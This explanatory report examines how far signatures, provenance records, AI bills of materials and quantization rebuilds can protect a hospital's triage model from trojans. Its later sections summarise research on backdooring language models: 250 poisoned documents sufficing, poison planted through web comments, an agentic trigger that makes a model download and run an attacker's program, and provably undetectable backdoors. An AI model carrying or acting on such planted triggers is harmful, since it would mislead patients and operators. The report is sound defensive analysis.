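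The network company Cisco points out that an organisation without this information can't tell whether a fault comes from the model, its parent, a related model or later fine-tuning. People then have to work it out by hand. With the list, the hospital can switch off two systems the same afternoon and start investigating a third.

The search finds models that might contain the trojan, but the hospital still has to test or replace each one, because a model derived from a trojaned one doesn't necessarily inherit the trojan. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately built backdoors survived fine-tuning, several kinds of safety training and even distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one. They add that these experiments don't show that every trait survives every change. A cautious hospital would stop using both models until someone had tested them.

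If researchers discover poisoned examples in a public dataset, the hospital can use the same search to find models whose records name that dataset. But only 39% of the records that Erfan and colleagues generated named any dataset, so the search would miss many of the models trained on the poisoned data.

### Testing a declared base model against the weights

An outsider can check some declarations about a model's ancestry, because a model's weights keep similarities to those of the model it was derived from. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, compares two models and scores from 0 to 1 how likely they are to share an origin. It can also compare a model with a database of about 150 known base models.

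The tool first compares the models' configurations, which takes milliseconds, and can classify some pairs as related on that basis alone. This stage provides weak evidence for a hospital testing a claim because, as Cisco itself notes, many companies build models to the same design, and a configuration file can't show whether one model's weights came from another.

If the configurations don't settle the question, the tool examines the weights in five ways. The simplest checks whether the weights in matching layers of the two models are correlated. Training normally starts from random numbers, so independently trained models have almost no correlation even when they have the same design. Quantization barely affects this check because it leaves each weight in place and changes its value only slightly, for example from 0.137 to 0.14.

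Another test uses the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. It compares the relationships between tokens in the two models, for instance how close "nurse" is to "doctor". Cisco says that these relationships are unique to a training run and survive fine-tuning. The remaining three tests compare the small layers that rescale numbers as they pass through the network, the sizes of the embeddings, and how the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.

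Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones, including some deliberately difficult pairs. The kit classified 96.4% of them correctly, with a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. That works out to three related pairs missed and one unrelated pair classified as related. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized descendant.

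Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model down to four layers. That explains the missed pairs better than the false match. At a rate of one false match in 56, comparing a model with 150 unrelated base models would produce two or three false matches. The real rate may well be lower, because Cisco picked hard cases. Nobody outside the company ran this test, and 111 pairs is a small sample.

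Other researchers published similar methods that summer. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a method that perfectly separated related from unrelated models in tests on small networks and GPT-2, an old language model. It also correctly identified which of ten public models were related to Llama 2. Its score is symmetric, so it can't show which of two related models came first. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) presents a method that sorts pairs of models by whether they have independent origins, belong to the same series or share a base. *modelDNA* describes a tool that needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of a 15-gigabyte download. For models that blend the weights of several others, the tool can estimate the share of each, and in one test its estimates were within 0.011 of the published figures.

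These tools sometimes use different definitions of related models. Thakur and Khoury treat a distilled model as unrelated to the original because it has new weights and only imitates the old model's behaviour. Under Cisco's definition, a model formally distilled from another is its descendant, but a model trained on text that another model generated is not. Cisco acknowledges that the industry has no consistent definition, so two reviewers can reasonably label the same pair differently. An AIBOM that lists an ancestor should therefore also state how the new model was derived from it.

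Chang and colleagues, a team from Cisco and the company VAIL, tested the kit on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA built some of these on its own base weights, some on Meta's Llama and some on Alibaba's Qwen, and it documents the base of each. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 20.9% of these neighbours for the Nemotron models built on Qwen, 11.9% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights and none for those built on Llama. A separate VAIL method, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs, put the three groups in the same order.

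The averages agree with NVIDIA's documents, but the share of Qwen neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. A hospital couldn't use this figure alone to tell which group a model of unknown origin belongs to. Chang and colleagues call the results evidence consistent with the documented lineage, but they don't accept similarity alone as proof of descent. They suggest using similarity to find inconsistencies and decide which models to examine more closely.

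None of the difficult cases Cisco describes involves someone trying to hide a model's ancestry. Someone could try to hide it by reordering the units within each layer, along with their connections, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's behavior. This would defeat a direct comparison of weights, but not necessarily a test based on relationships between tokens.

The hospital could use the kit to compare the volunteer's 4-bit copy with the publisher's triage-8b. If the score were very low, the ancestor listed in the AIBOM would probably be false, and the hospital should not use the file. A high score would support the volunteer's statement that the copy came from triage-8b. But the copy would also score high if the volunteer had fine-tuned a trojan into triage-8b before quantizing it, because the poisoned copy would still be a descendant of triage-8b.

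## Do the checks reach the copy that people run?

Signing helps the hospital only if the publisher signs the model, somebody checks the signature, and the model then runs from the files that passed. A few large companies now sign their models but leave users to check the signatures. People who run models on their own machines tend to use quantized copies, which the publisher's signature doesn't cover.

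### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and it says it is the first major model hub to offer signatures. In another document, about how it develops software, NVIDIA describes complete coverage as an eventual goal, but that wording is probably older.

IBM signs its Granite models with tools from Sigstore's Model Transparency project. When it released Granite 4.0, IBM said its models were the first to be cryptographically signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). NVIDIA had been signing models for at least six months by then, so the claim can only be true if it means the first models to be both signed and certified.

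Hubs could also offer signing to everyone who uploads a model. OpenSSF describes an experiment that added Sigstore to Kaggle and tied each signed model to its author's identity, and OpenSSF recommends the approach to other hubs. The experiment is good evidence that a hub can offer signing, but it provides little evidence that many publishers would sign their models. NVIDIA and IBM sign only their own models, so their example doesn't show how common signatures are among the two million models on Hugging Face.

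NVIDIA and IBM both leave signature checking to the user. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares the checksums of the files it downloads, which catches damaged files. To check who signed the files, users have to install two programs and obtain an access key. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* starts with three commands that fetch the large weight files, because a plain copy of the repository may contain only small placeholders for them. The user then installs model-signing and runs a command that includes the signer's address. The instructions give the version as 1.0.1, but the command beside them installs 1.1.1.

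A careful administrator can follow these steps once. A server that restarts at three in the morning needs software that does it automatically.

### How package registries compare

Ordinary software has had longer to work on this. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveyed several registries in October 2026. Linux distributions are far ahead. Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines, from source uploaded by a vetted group of people, and sign the results. The standard installers, apt and dnf, accept only packages with the distribution's signature, so users get the check by default.

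Package registries for programming languages work more like Hugging Face. Anyone with an account can upload, and the uploader may have built the package on a laptop. If the registry signs every upload, the signature protects users against a tampered mirror, but a package uploaded with a stolen password gets the same signature as a genuine one.

Several of these registries have therefore added "trusted publishing". The project's build service proves its identity to the registry and receives a credential that lasts only a short time, so nobody has to store a long-lived password. The registry then knows which workflow uploaded each file, which makes it easy to produce an attestation automatically:

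| System | Evidence | When it appears automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Debian, Fedora | Signature on packages the distribution built | Always |
| npm (JavaScript) | SLSA provenance and a publishing attestation | Trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab, since July 2025 |
| PyPI (Python) | Attestation naming the workflow that uploaded the file | Trusted publishing with the standard upload tool, since November 2024 |
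| RubyGems (Ruby) | Sigstore attestation | Publishing from GitHub, in the 4.1 series |
| NVIDIA and IBM models | Model signature | When the publisher runs the signing program |

npm introduced provenance in April 2023 as an option that developers had to switch on. It now comes as a by-product of publishing in the recommended way. Model publishers could get the same convenience if a hub's upload tool signed models by default. It would be harder to attest how a publisher trained a large model, because npm produces provenance only for packages built on GitHub's or GitLab's cloud machines, and publishers usually train large models on their own clusters.

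The older signing scheme in RubyGems shows how optional checks can go unused. Authors can sign packages with a certificate, but the installer checks the signature only if the user adds a command option, and RubyGems' own guide describes the scheme as rarely used. Model signing currently requires similar extra effort from both publishers and users. Nesbitt also mentions a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which identified complicated implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles to adoption.

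Trusted publishing has had a problem much like Hugging Face's reusable account names. Researchers reported that npm linked a package to its source repository by name rather than by a permanent identifier, so whoever took over the name could inherit the link. npm now cancels links that nobody has validated within 48 hours.

### Checking a model as a server starts

Many organisations run their models on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on a group of machines. Each program is packaged with everything it needs in a container image. Administrators can set Kubernetes to reject any image without a valid signature before the program starts.

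Model weights usually don't go through this check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes. KServe normally leaves the weights out of the image, because they are large and change on a different schedule from the software. A small helper program downloads them from a storage service or model hub when the server starts. By then Kubernetes has finished its checks, and the helper doesn't make any. If an intruder has replaced the files in storage, the server will load the replacements and start answering requests. Kliukovkin writes that enforcing signatures on this path "remains manual".

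A Sigstore add-on that Red Hat distributes fills part of the gap by inserting a signature check into programs that an administrator has labelled. Kliukovkin objects that it works only where someone has remembered to apply the label, and that it has no information about how KServe downloaded the files.

Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's helper. In strict mode, the server would refuse to start if the check failed for any reason, including a missing signature. A more lenient mode would start the server anyway and record a warning, which might be useful during a changeover. The administrator could also specify the model's name and version, so that an intruder couldn't substitute a different or older model from the same signer. This would protect the hospital from the publisher's faulty March release, provided the publisher included the version in what it signed.

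KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin published the study. Even in strict mode, the helper would check the files only once. If the main program crashed and restarted by itself, it would reuse the files without another check, even if another program with access to their folder had altered them.

Another solution is to package the model as a container image too, so that the existing tools can check it. Kliukovkin wrote the code that lets KServe do this without extra helper programs, and the project has adopted it. Today's signature tools still need special configuration to detect a model delivered this way. Apart from security, operators have a reason to switch because each machine keeps a copy of the image, which makes later starts faster. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140-gigabyte model, starting another copy on a machine that already had the image took 11.7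 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes to download the model again. The first start took about twice as long as an ordinary download.

### What hashing costs

The time needed to hash a large model is a common argument against checking it at every start. Kliukovkin measured this with files the size of models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
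| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Download, then hash | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing the larger model in a separate pass afterwards added 53% to the time, because the test machine had only 32 gigabytes of memory and had to read all 140 gigabytes back from disk. For a model the size of the hospital's, a separate check would add perhaps fifteen seconds, which is too little to justify skipping it.

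These tests used a fairly slow disk that delivered only about 63 megabytes a second. With much faster storage, hashing could become the slowest step. Kliukovkin measured only the hashing. Checking a signature through Sigstore may add some network traffic, though the amount doesn't depend on the model's size.

Graphics cards can speed up the hashing. *Sentry* describes a system that loads the weights onto the card, divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of them at once. It then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as Sigstore's ordinary method on a CPU. The gains were smallest for SHA-256, the usual choice for signing models, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Across all the designs and models tested, SHA-256 ran 1.1 to 30 times as fast on the card.

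The largest model in those tests had 1.6 billion weights and was 8.6 gigabytes, about half the size of the hospital's 16-bit download. Hashing it on the processor took up to 26 seconds. A hash computed in pairs differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the hospital could use this method only if the publisher had signed that kind of hash. The system hashes the weights, so the tokenizer and chat template would need a separate check.

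Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, make a similar case for models of 100 gigabytes or more. They say that hashing one takes several minutes on a processor and seconds on a graphics card, but they give no test timings to support this. They also say that if a program checks the weights on the processor and then copies them to the graphics card, an attacker with access to the machine's memory could change them in the short interval between. Hashing on the card removes the copying step. But an attacker who controls the machine could still interfere with the hashing program, and Spoczynski and Melara's protection against that depends on future Intel hardware.

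### Checking the bytes that are loaded

An attacker can exploit a gap between checking and loading without access to a computer's memory. In July 2026 the company Zafran Security published several flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image-generation models. People download the library about seven million times a month. It has a safeguard that should stop a model's own code from running unless the user allows it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the library applied the safeguard at one point and loaded the code at another.

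In one flaw, the library contacted the hub twice, checked what it received the first time, and used what it received the second time. If somebody changed the repository in between, an interval of about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests, the library ran code it had not checked. In another, the library skipped the check when it loaded a model from a local copy. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models.

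A signature check can fail in the same way as the safeguard, which doesn't involve signatures. Suppose the hospital's IT staff download triage-8b to a folder and verify its signature. Their script then asks the loading library for publisher/triage-8b by name, and the library fetches a fresh copy from the hub, so the staff run a copy they haven't checked. They should give the library the path of the verified folder and block the library from going online. They should also make sure other programs can't write to that folder.

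The hospital has a larger gap of the same kind if it verifies the publisher's 16-bit release and then runs the volunteer's 4-bit copy. A signature check can't show that the copy was made from the release, but someone could quantize the release again with the volunteer's program and settings and see whether the result is identical to the copy.

### Can anyone rebuild the popular copies?

Software developers already use this method for packages. Liu and Tsai note that in Debian's continuous tests, more than 96% of packages come out byte for byte the same when built twice under different conditions. They set out to measure how many quantized models an outsider could rebuild in the same way.

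In August 2026 they took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face. Two contained no weights, which left 198, from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai picked one file from each, usually a 4-bit one, and read the descriptive data at the start of the file. To count as verifiable, a repository had to provide four things:

- the full-precision weights that the quantizer started from
- the version of the quantizing program
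- the calibration file, if the quantizer used one
- the environment in which someone had built the quantizing program, such as the compiler and the type of processor

Each of the 198 repositories lacked at least one of the full-precision weights, any calibration file, and the record of the program and its environment. In 148 of them (about 75%), only the record was missing. That count is generous because it includes repositories whose declared base model has public weights, even if the quantized copy comes from a fine-tuned version of that model. It falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain the full-precision file.

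The result of zero is less bad than it sounds, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the environment, so no file could have met that condition from its own data. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched all 198 model pages. Nineteen named the release of llama.cpp, the program that made the files, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use a standard template. None named the compiler or processor type. Someone without a record may succeed by trying likely environments, and Liu and Tsai did so for at least three of the 198 files. For 44 of the files, they did not establish that the environment affects the result.

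### Why honest copies differ

Quantizing a model repeatedly on one machine gives the same file, but using a different type of processor can change the result. Liu and Tsai ran 16 combinations of machine, program and file type ten times each, and every repeat produced an identical file. When they moved to a machine with a different type of processor, three of the four file types they tested came out different.

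The difference starts with a common calculation, multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Some processors can do both steps at once and round only the final result, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. The method used depends on the compiler, which turns the source code into a program, and the compiler's default depends on the processor.

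The quantizer repeats this calculation many times to choose the scale for a block of weights, trying several scales and keeping the one that reproduces the weights with the smallest error. If two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks, and the whole block is then stored with a different scale. For example, a weight of 0.112 gets the code 6 with a scale of 0.02, but 5 with a scale of 0.0205. This example exaggerates the difference between the scales, but changing a single code is enough to change the file's hash completely.

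Neither file is wrong. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the two methods gave different values for about 0.22% of the weights, and most of those differed only slightly. Liu and Tsai measured the perplexity of both versions, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and got 10.744 and 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Both machines produced the same result for an 8-bit format that doesn't search for a scale.

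One compiler setting prevents the program from combining the two steps. With that setting, files of all four types were identical on both machines. A developer proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp use it by default, and the proposal was still open in September.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight published files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. They chose a publisher who discloses more than most, including the full-precision weights, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release. With only the information on the model pages, they could rebuild one of the eight. They needed two more settings for the others.

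One was the rounding setting. The other was the exact mixture of precisions in the file. "Q4_K_M", the name of a popular 4-bit format, suggests a single recipe, but a publisher can store some parts of the model more precisely than others. For the newer models, this publisher had left some parts at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8 bits, without mentioning it on the page. Rebuilders can read the mixture from the published file itself. When Liu and Tsai supplied both settings, the results were much better:

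| Information used | 4-bit files rebuilt | 8-bit files rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Model page only | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Both settings added, x86 processor | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Both settings added, Arm processor | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The two extra failures on the Arm processor were harmless because, in blocks where every weight is zero, the two kinds of processor write different codes for the same number. The 4-bit file that failed everywhere came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts to the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and setting, and none reproduced the file. The closest matched 170 of its 339 blocks of weights.

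The method also worked on a model from another company, a Granite model with about three billion weights. Liu and Tsai reproduced 263 of the 363 parts of its 4-bit file from the page alone, and all 363 once they copied the mixture of precisions. They also rebuilt all 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen model, none of which they could reproduce from the page alone. These results are encouraging, but all the files came from one unusually open publisher.

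To rebuild a quantized model exactly, other people also need the publisher's calibration file, so the publisher has to provide it with its hash. The publisher makes this file by running the model on sample text and recording which weights matter most, and the quantizer is designed to preserve those weights more accurately. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same text with the same release of llama.cpp, but all 186 entries came out slightly different, typically by about five parts in 100,000. When they quantized the model with their recreated calibration file, 141 of the 335 parts of the model file changed.

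### A signed copy or a faithful one

The volunteer's own signature on the 4-bit file would show who made it, but not that it was made from the publisher's original. Liu and Tsai argue that to establish this, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare the results, which works only if everyone who does it honestly gets the same file.

Liu and Tsai propose that the volunteer sign a list of everything that went into the copy: the hash of the full-precision weights, the mixture of precisions, the hash of the calibration file, the environment, and the tokenizer and chat template. Independent rebuilders would follow the list and report whether they got the same file, publishing their signed reports in a public log like Sigstore's. The hospital would only have to read the reports. If the rounding is consistent, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy.

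The current standards don't cover all of this information. A draft submitted to the IETF, for example, records a hash of the quantizing program, which identifies the program but isn't enough to build an equivalent one on another machine.

Checking a random sample of blocks saves a rebuilder less time than it seems to, partly because the rebuilder must still download the entire original to confirm its hash. If a file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the rebuilder checks k, the chance of finding at least one altered block is at least 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks in Liu and Tsai's calculation. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the rebuilder would need to check about 800,000, or 3% of the file, for a 95% chance of finding one. If the attacker altered only one, the rebuilder would have to check 95% of the file for the same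 chance.

A rebuilder who can't match the file exactly could check how much it differs from the rebuilt version. Liu and Tsai tested this by changing randomly chosen weights in a 1.5-billion-weight model, and found that differences between machines could hide about two million small changes. They also made a small, targeted change that led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected it. The same approach failed on another of their three prompts, but it worked often enough that they advise relying on exact matches.

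### What an exact match misses

An exact match shows that quantizing a particular full-precision file produces the 4-bit file, but the hospital still has to ask where the full-precision file came from. In most of the trial, Liu and Tsai started from the volunteer's own full-precision file, because people who quantize models usually convert the publisher's release to GGUF before shrinking it. If the volunteer had added a trojan before that conversion, the rebuilt copy would contain the same trojan and still match.

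A rebuilder can close this gap by also repeating the conversion from the publisher's signed release. Liu and Tsai did this for one model with 1.5 billion weights, and the result was identical to the volunteer's full-precision file. With both steps repeated, the hospital could trace the 4-bit weights back to the publisher's signed files.

The chat template needs its own check, because Liu and Tsai compared only the weights and took the tokenizer and template for their rebuilt files from the volunteer's version. A template with hidden instructions, like the ones Fogel and colleagues made, would pass this test. The hospital should compare the template in the 4-bit file with the one in the publisher's release. A dishonest volunteer might also choose a calibration file that harms the model. The signed list would show which file the volunteer used but not whether it was a reasonable choice.

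Rebuilding also can't detect a fault in the publisher's original. If triage-8b has a trojan, a faithful copy will probably have it too. A more difficult case is an original prepared to behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. Liu and Tsai cite several research papers that demonstrate such attacks, including one aimed at GGUF. In these attacks the quantizer is honest, every rebuilder gets the same file, and the publisher's signature is valid. When Liu and Tsai ran the published code for one of them on a small model, the attack didn't work, but they describe their attempt as preliminary.

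Some researchers have suggested defending against these attacks by changing how the quantizer rounds the weights. But the resulting file would no longer match other rebuilders' files, so the hospital could no longer check it by exact comparison.

The hospital can't avoid this kind of attack by verifying the 16-bit release and quantizing it on its own machine, because the quantization would activate the hidden behaviour. Tests on the 16-bit version wouldn't reveal that behaviour, so the staff should run tests on the 4-bit file that the triage computer will use.

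## Why can none of these show that a model is free of trojans?

Even if the hospital does every check available to it and traces the 4-bit weights on its triage computer to files the publisher signed, the computer will still run any trojan that was in those files.

### One result for two different models

The program that verifies a signature uses only the files' hashes, the signature, and the key or identity that the hospital expects. It never loads the weights or gives the model a note to summarise, so the model's behaviour can't affect the result.

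Suppose the publisher has two versions of triage-8b, a clean one and one in which an engineer has planted a trojan that marks a patient as low urgency whenever the note contains a certain phrase. The signing program also only hashes files, so it accepts either folder. If the publisher signs both, the hospital gets "Verification succeeded" for both and can't tell from that result which version it has.

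The hospital may still feel reassured, since a reputable company probably wouldn't sign a trojaned model on purpose. This is a sensible reason to use the model, but it comes from what the hospital already believed about the company, and the signature only confirms that the files are the company's.

A failed check doesn't show how a model behaves either. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in a signed file, the check fails, though the model is as safe as before. If the hospital found a trojan in the signed weights and trained it away, the repaired model would fail the check, while the trojaned original would still pass.

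Neither a badge nor an AI bill of materials would show which of these two models is clean. Both could appear in the same verified account, and their entries in a bill of materials could be identical except for the hash, which doesn't show whether a model contains a trojan.

A provenance attestation comes closer, because it describes the training. It could rule out a trojan only if it listed everything that influenced the weights, someone established that every item was free of poison, and clean inputs guaranteed a clean model. A strict build platform might produce a nearly complete list, but nobody can vouch for every page of the web text behind a general-purpose model. Clean inputs also don't guarantee a clean model, because a dishonest trainer can use clean data and the standard method and still plant a trojan through the random numbers that training starts from.

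### Five ways in

A trojan can get into the hospital's model by five main routes:

1. The publisher plants it deliberately.
2. The publisher collects poisoned training data without knowing it.
3. An employee or an intruder alters the training.
4. Someone changes the files after release, or uploads altered files under an imitation of the publisher's name.
5. A repackager, such as the volunteer who made the 4-bit copy, adds it.

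The table assumes that the hospital uses each measure properly, for example by getting the signer's identity from somewhere other than the download page.

| Route | Signature | Verified account | Provenance attestation | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher plants it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Poisoned data | No effect | No effect | Helps to trace the dataset afterwards | Helps to trace the dataset afterwards, if declared |
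| Altered training | No effect | No effect | Narrows the route, most at SLSA Build L3 | No effect |
| Changed or imitated files | Closes the route, unless the attacker can sign as the publisher | Narrows the route by exposing lookalike accounts | Closes the route in the same way as a signature | Narrows the route if signed and complete with hashes |
| Repackager | Closes the route only for people who run the publisher's own files | Steers people to the publisher's own files | Narrows the route if others can rebuild the copy | Names the claimed original |

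These measures can block a route only if the trojan is added after the publisher signs the model. On the first three routes, the trojan is already in the files at signing, so the signature protects the trojaned weights from alteration just as it would protect clean ones.

Provenance helps somewhat with the third route, but an attacker who works through the official process may leave a record with nothing wrong in it, as the attackers who published malicious TanStack packages did.

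Rebuilding the copy, as Liu and Tsai did, can expose a dishonest repackager on the fifth route, but a trojan from one of the first three routes would still be in the rebuilt copy.

All five routes also apply to triage-8b's base model, and a hospital that fine-tunes triage-8b on its notes could add a trojan too.

### How much poisoned data is enough

The second route deserves the most attention from people who trust their publisher, because an honest publisher doesn't protect them from it. The risk depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Researchers used to express this amount as a share of the training data, often 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. If the share were what mattered, large models would be hard to poison because their datasets are so big.

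Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch. They used four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

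The trojan was a simple one, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger string and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the trojan as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

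The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, even though it had seen more than twenty times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poison by extra clean text. They also found that the attacker needed fewer poisoned examples when these were spread over more training steps, probably because the model learns the trojan over a series of separate updates. Extra clean data made little difference in fine-tuning either. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the hospital's model, to obey harmful requests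 when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned ones required.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant and to notice, and a nurse who saw it in a triage summary would report it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated policy for stealing data. The researchers put the poison straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether a publisher's filters would have removed it. They also didn't give the models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the trojan.

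### Getting the poison in

Two studies from 2026 address some of these gaps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under a web article would end up in training data. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments with poisoned ones in saved pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many model publishers train on. They then ran the pages through a standard set of filters.

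| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Comment remains when software extracts the text | 71.9% |
| Page passes the length, language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to land 250 documents. Graf and colleagues estimate 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. But the estimate favors the attacker, because it counts each short comment as a full poisoned document. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain only a few percent as much poisoned text, and nobody has shown that so little is enough.

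Some publishers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims they had planted. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because the crawler doesn't save their text.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a trojan could survive the whole process of making an assistant and then do real damage. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models for three more rounds on clean data, teaching them to follow instructions and run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. The attacker can change what the trojan does at any time by replacing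 that program, without changing the weights.

One trigger was a folder path containing the word "anthropic", as if the attacker were targeting that company. No one would have to insert this trigger into the model's input, because such paths would already be on the company's machines. After all the clean training, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests that contained such a path. None of these paths had appeared in the poisoned training data. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

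The form of the poisoned documents mattered a great deal. Documents that imitated a conversation in which an assistant obeys the trigger had a success rate of 3.2%, when 92.7% was possible. The successful documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note that a certain folder needs a certain command, so a filter looking for suspicious conversations wouldn't catch them.

Tests on normal inputs did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On a standard set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models never issued the malicious command.

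But 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to post on nearly 400 million pages. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model still issued the command on 1.4% of triggered requests, though this result comes from a single training run.

The two studies also found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the trojan. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, and found that a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after instruction training, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The difference may come from the trigger, because instruction training works on ordinary answers, where a general preference shows up, and hardly affects behaviour that appears only with a trigger. Neither team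 tested a model as large as the best current ones.

An attacker could target a hospital in the same way, using the name of its ambulance service as the trigger. Other users of the model would never see the trojan's effects. The hospital would have a better chance than usual of detecting it, because the name would appear in many of its old notes, and testing the model on those notes might reveal a pattern.

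### A proof that some trojans are undetectable

These experiments show that trojans are hard to keep out, and a publisher who wants to plant one has more powerful methods. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a trojan that no practical test will find.

One example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on old applications. But the company keeps a secret key that it can use to work out how to change a few unimportant digits of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

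The first of the two constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects model files. The trainer adds a component that reads certain digits of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly as it would without the component. A tester who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Even a tester who has seen several triggered inputs can't make a new one, whereas anyone who learns a trigger phrase can use it.

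This construction is less useful against the hospital, which has the weights and could look for the extra component. The second construction remains hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that works as follows:

1. A program draws a large set of random directions.
2. For each input, it measures how far the input lies along each direction and takes the cosine of the result, a value between −1 and 1 that rises and falls like a wave.
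3. Training finds a weighted sum of these values. The loan is approved if the sum is positive and refused if it is negative.

The dishonest trainer changes only the first step, drawing directions that look random but all have a hidden relation to one secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an application shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which changes the sign of its value. For example, the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, and the cosine of 240 degrees is −0.5. The sum therefore changes sign too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

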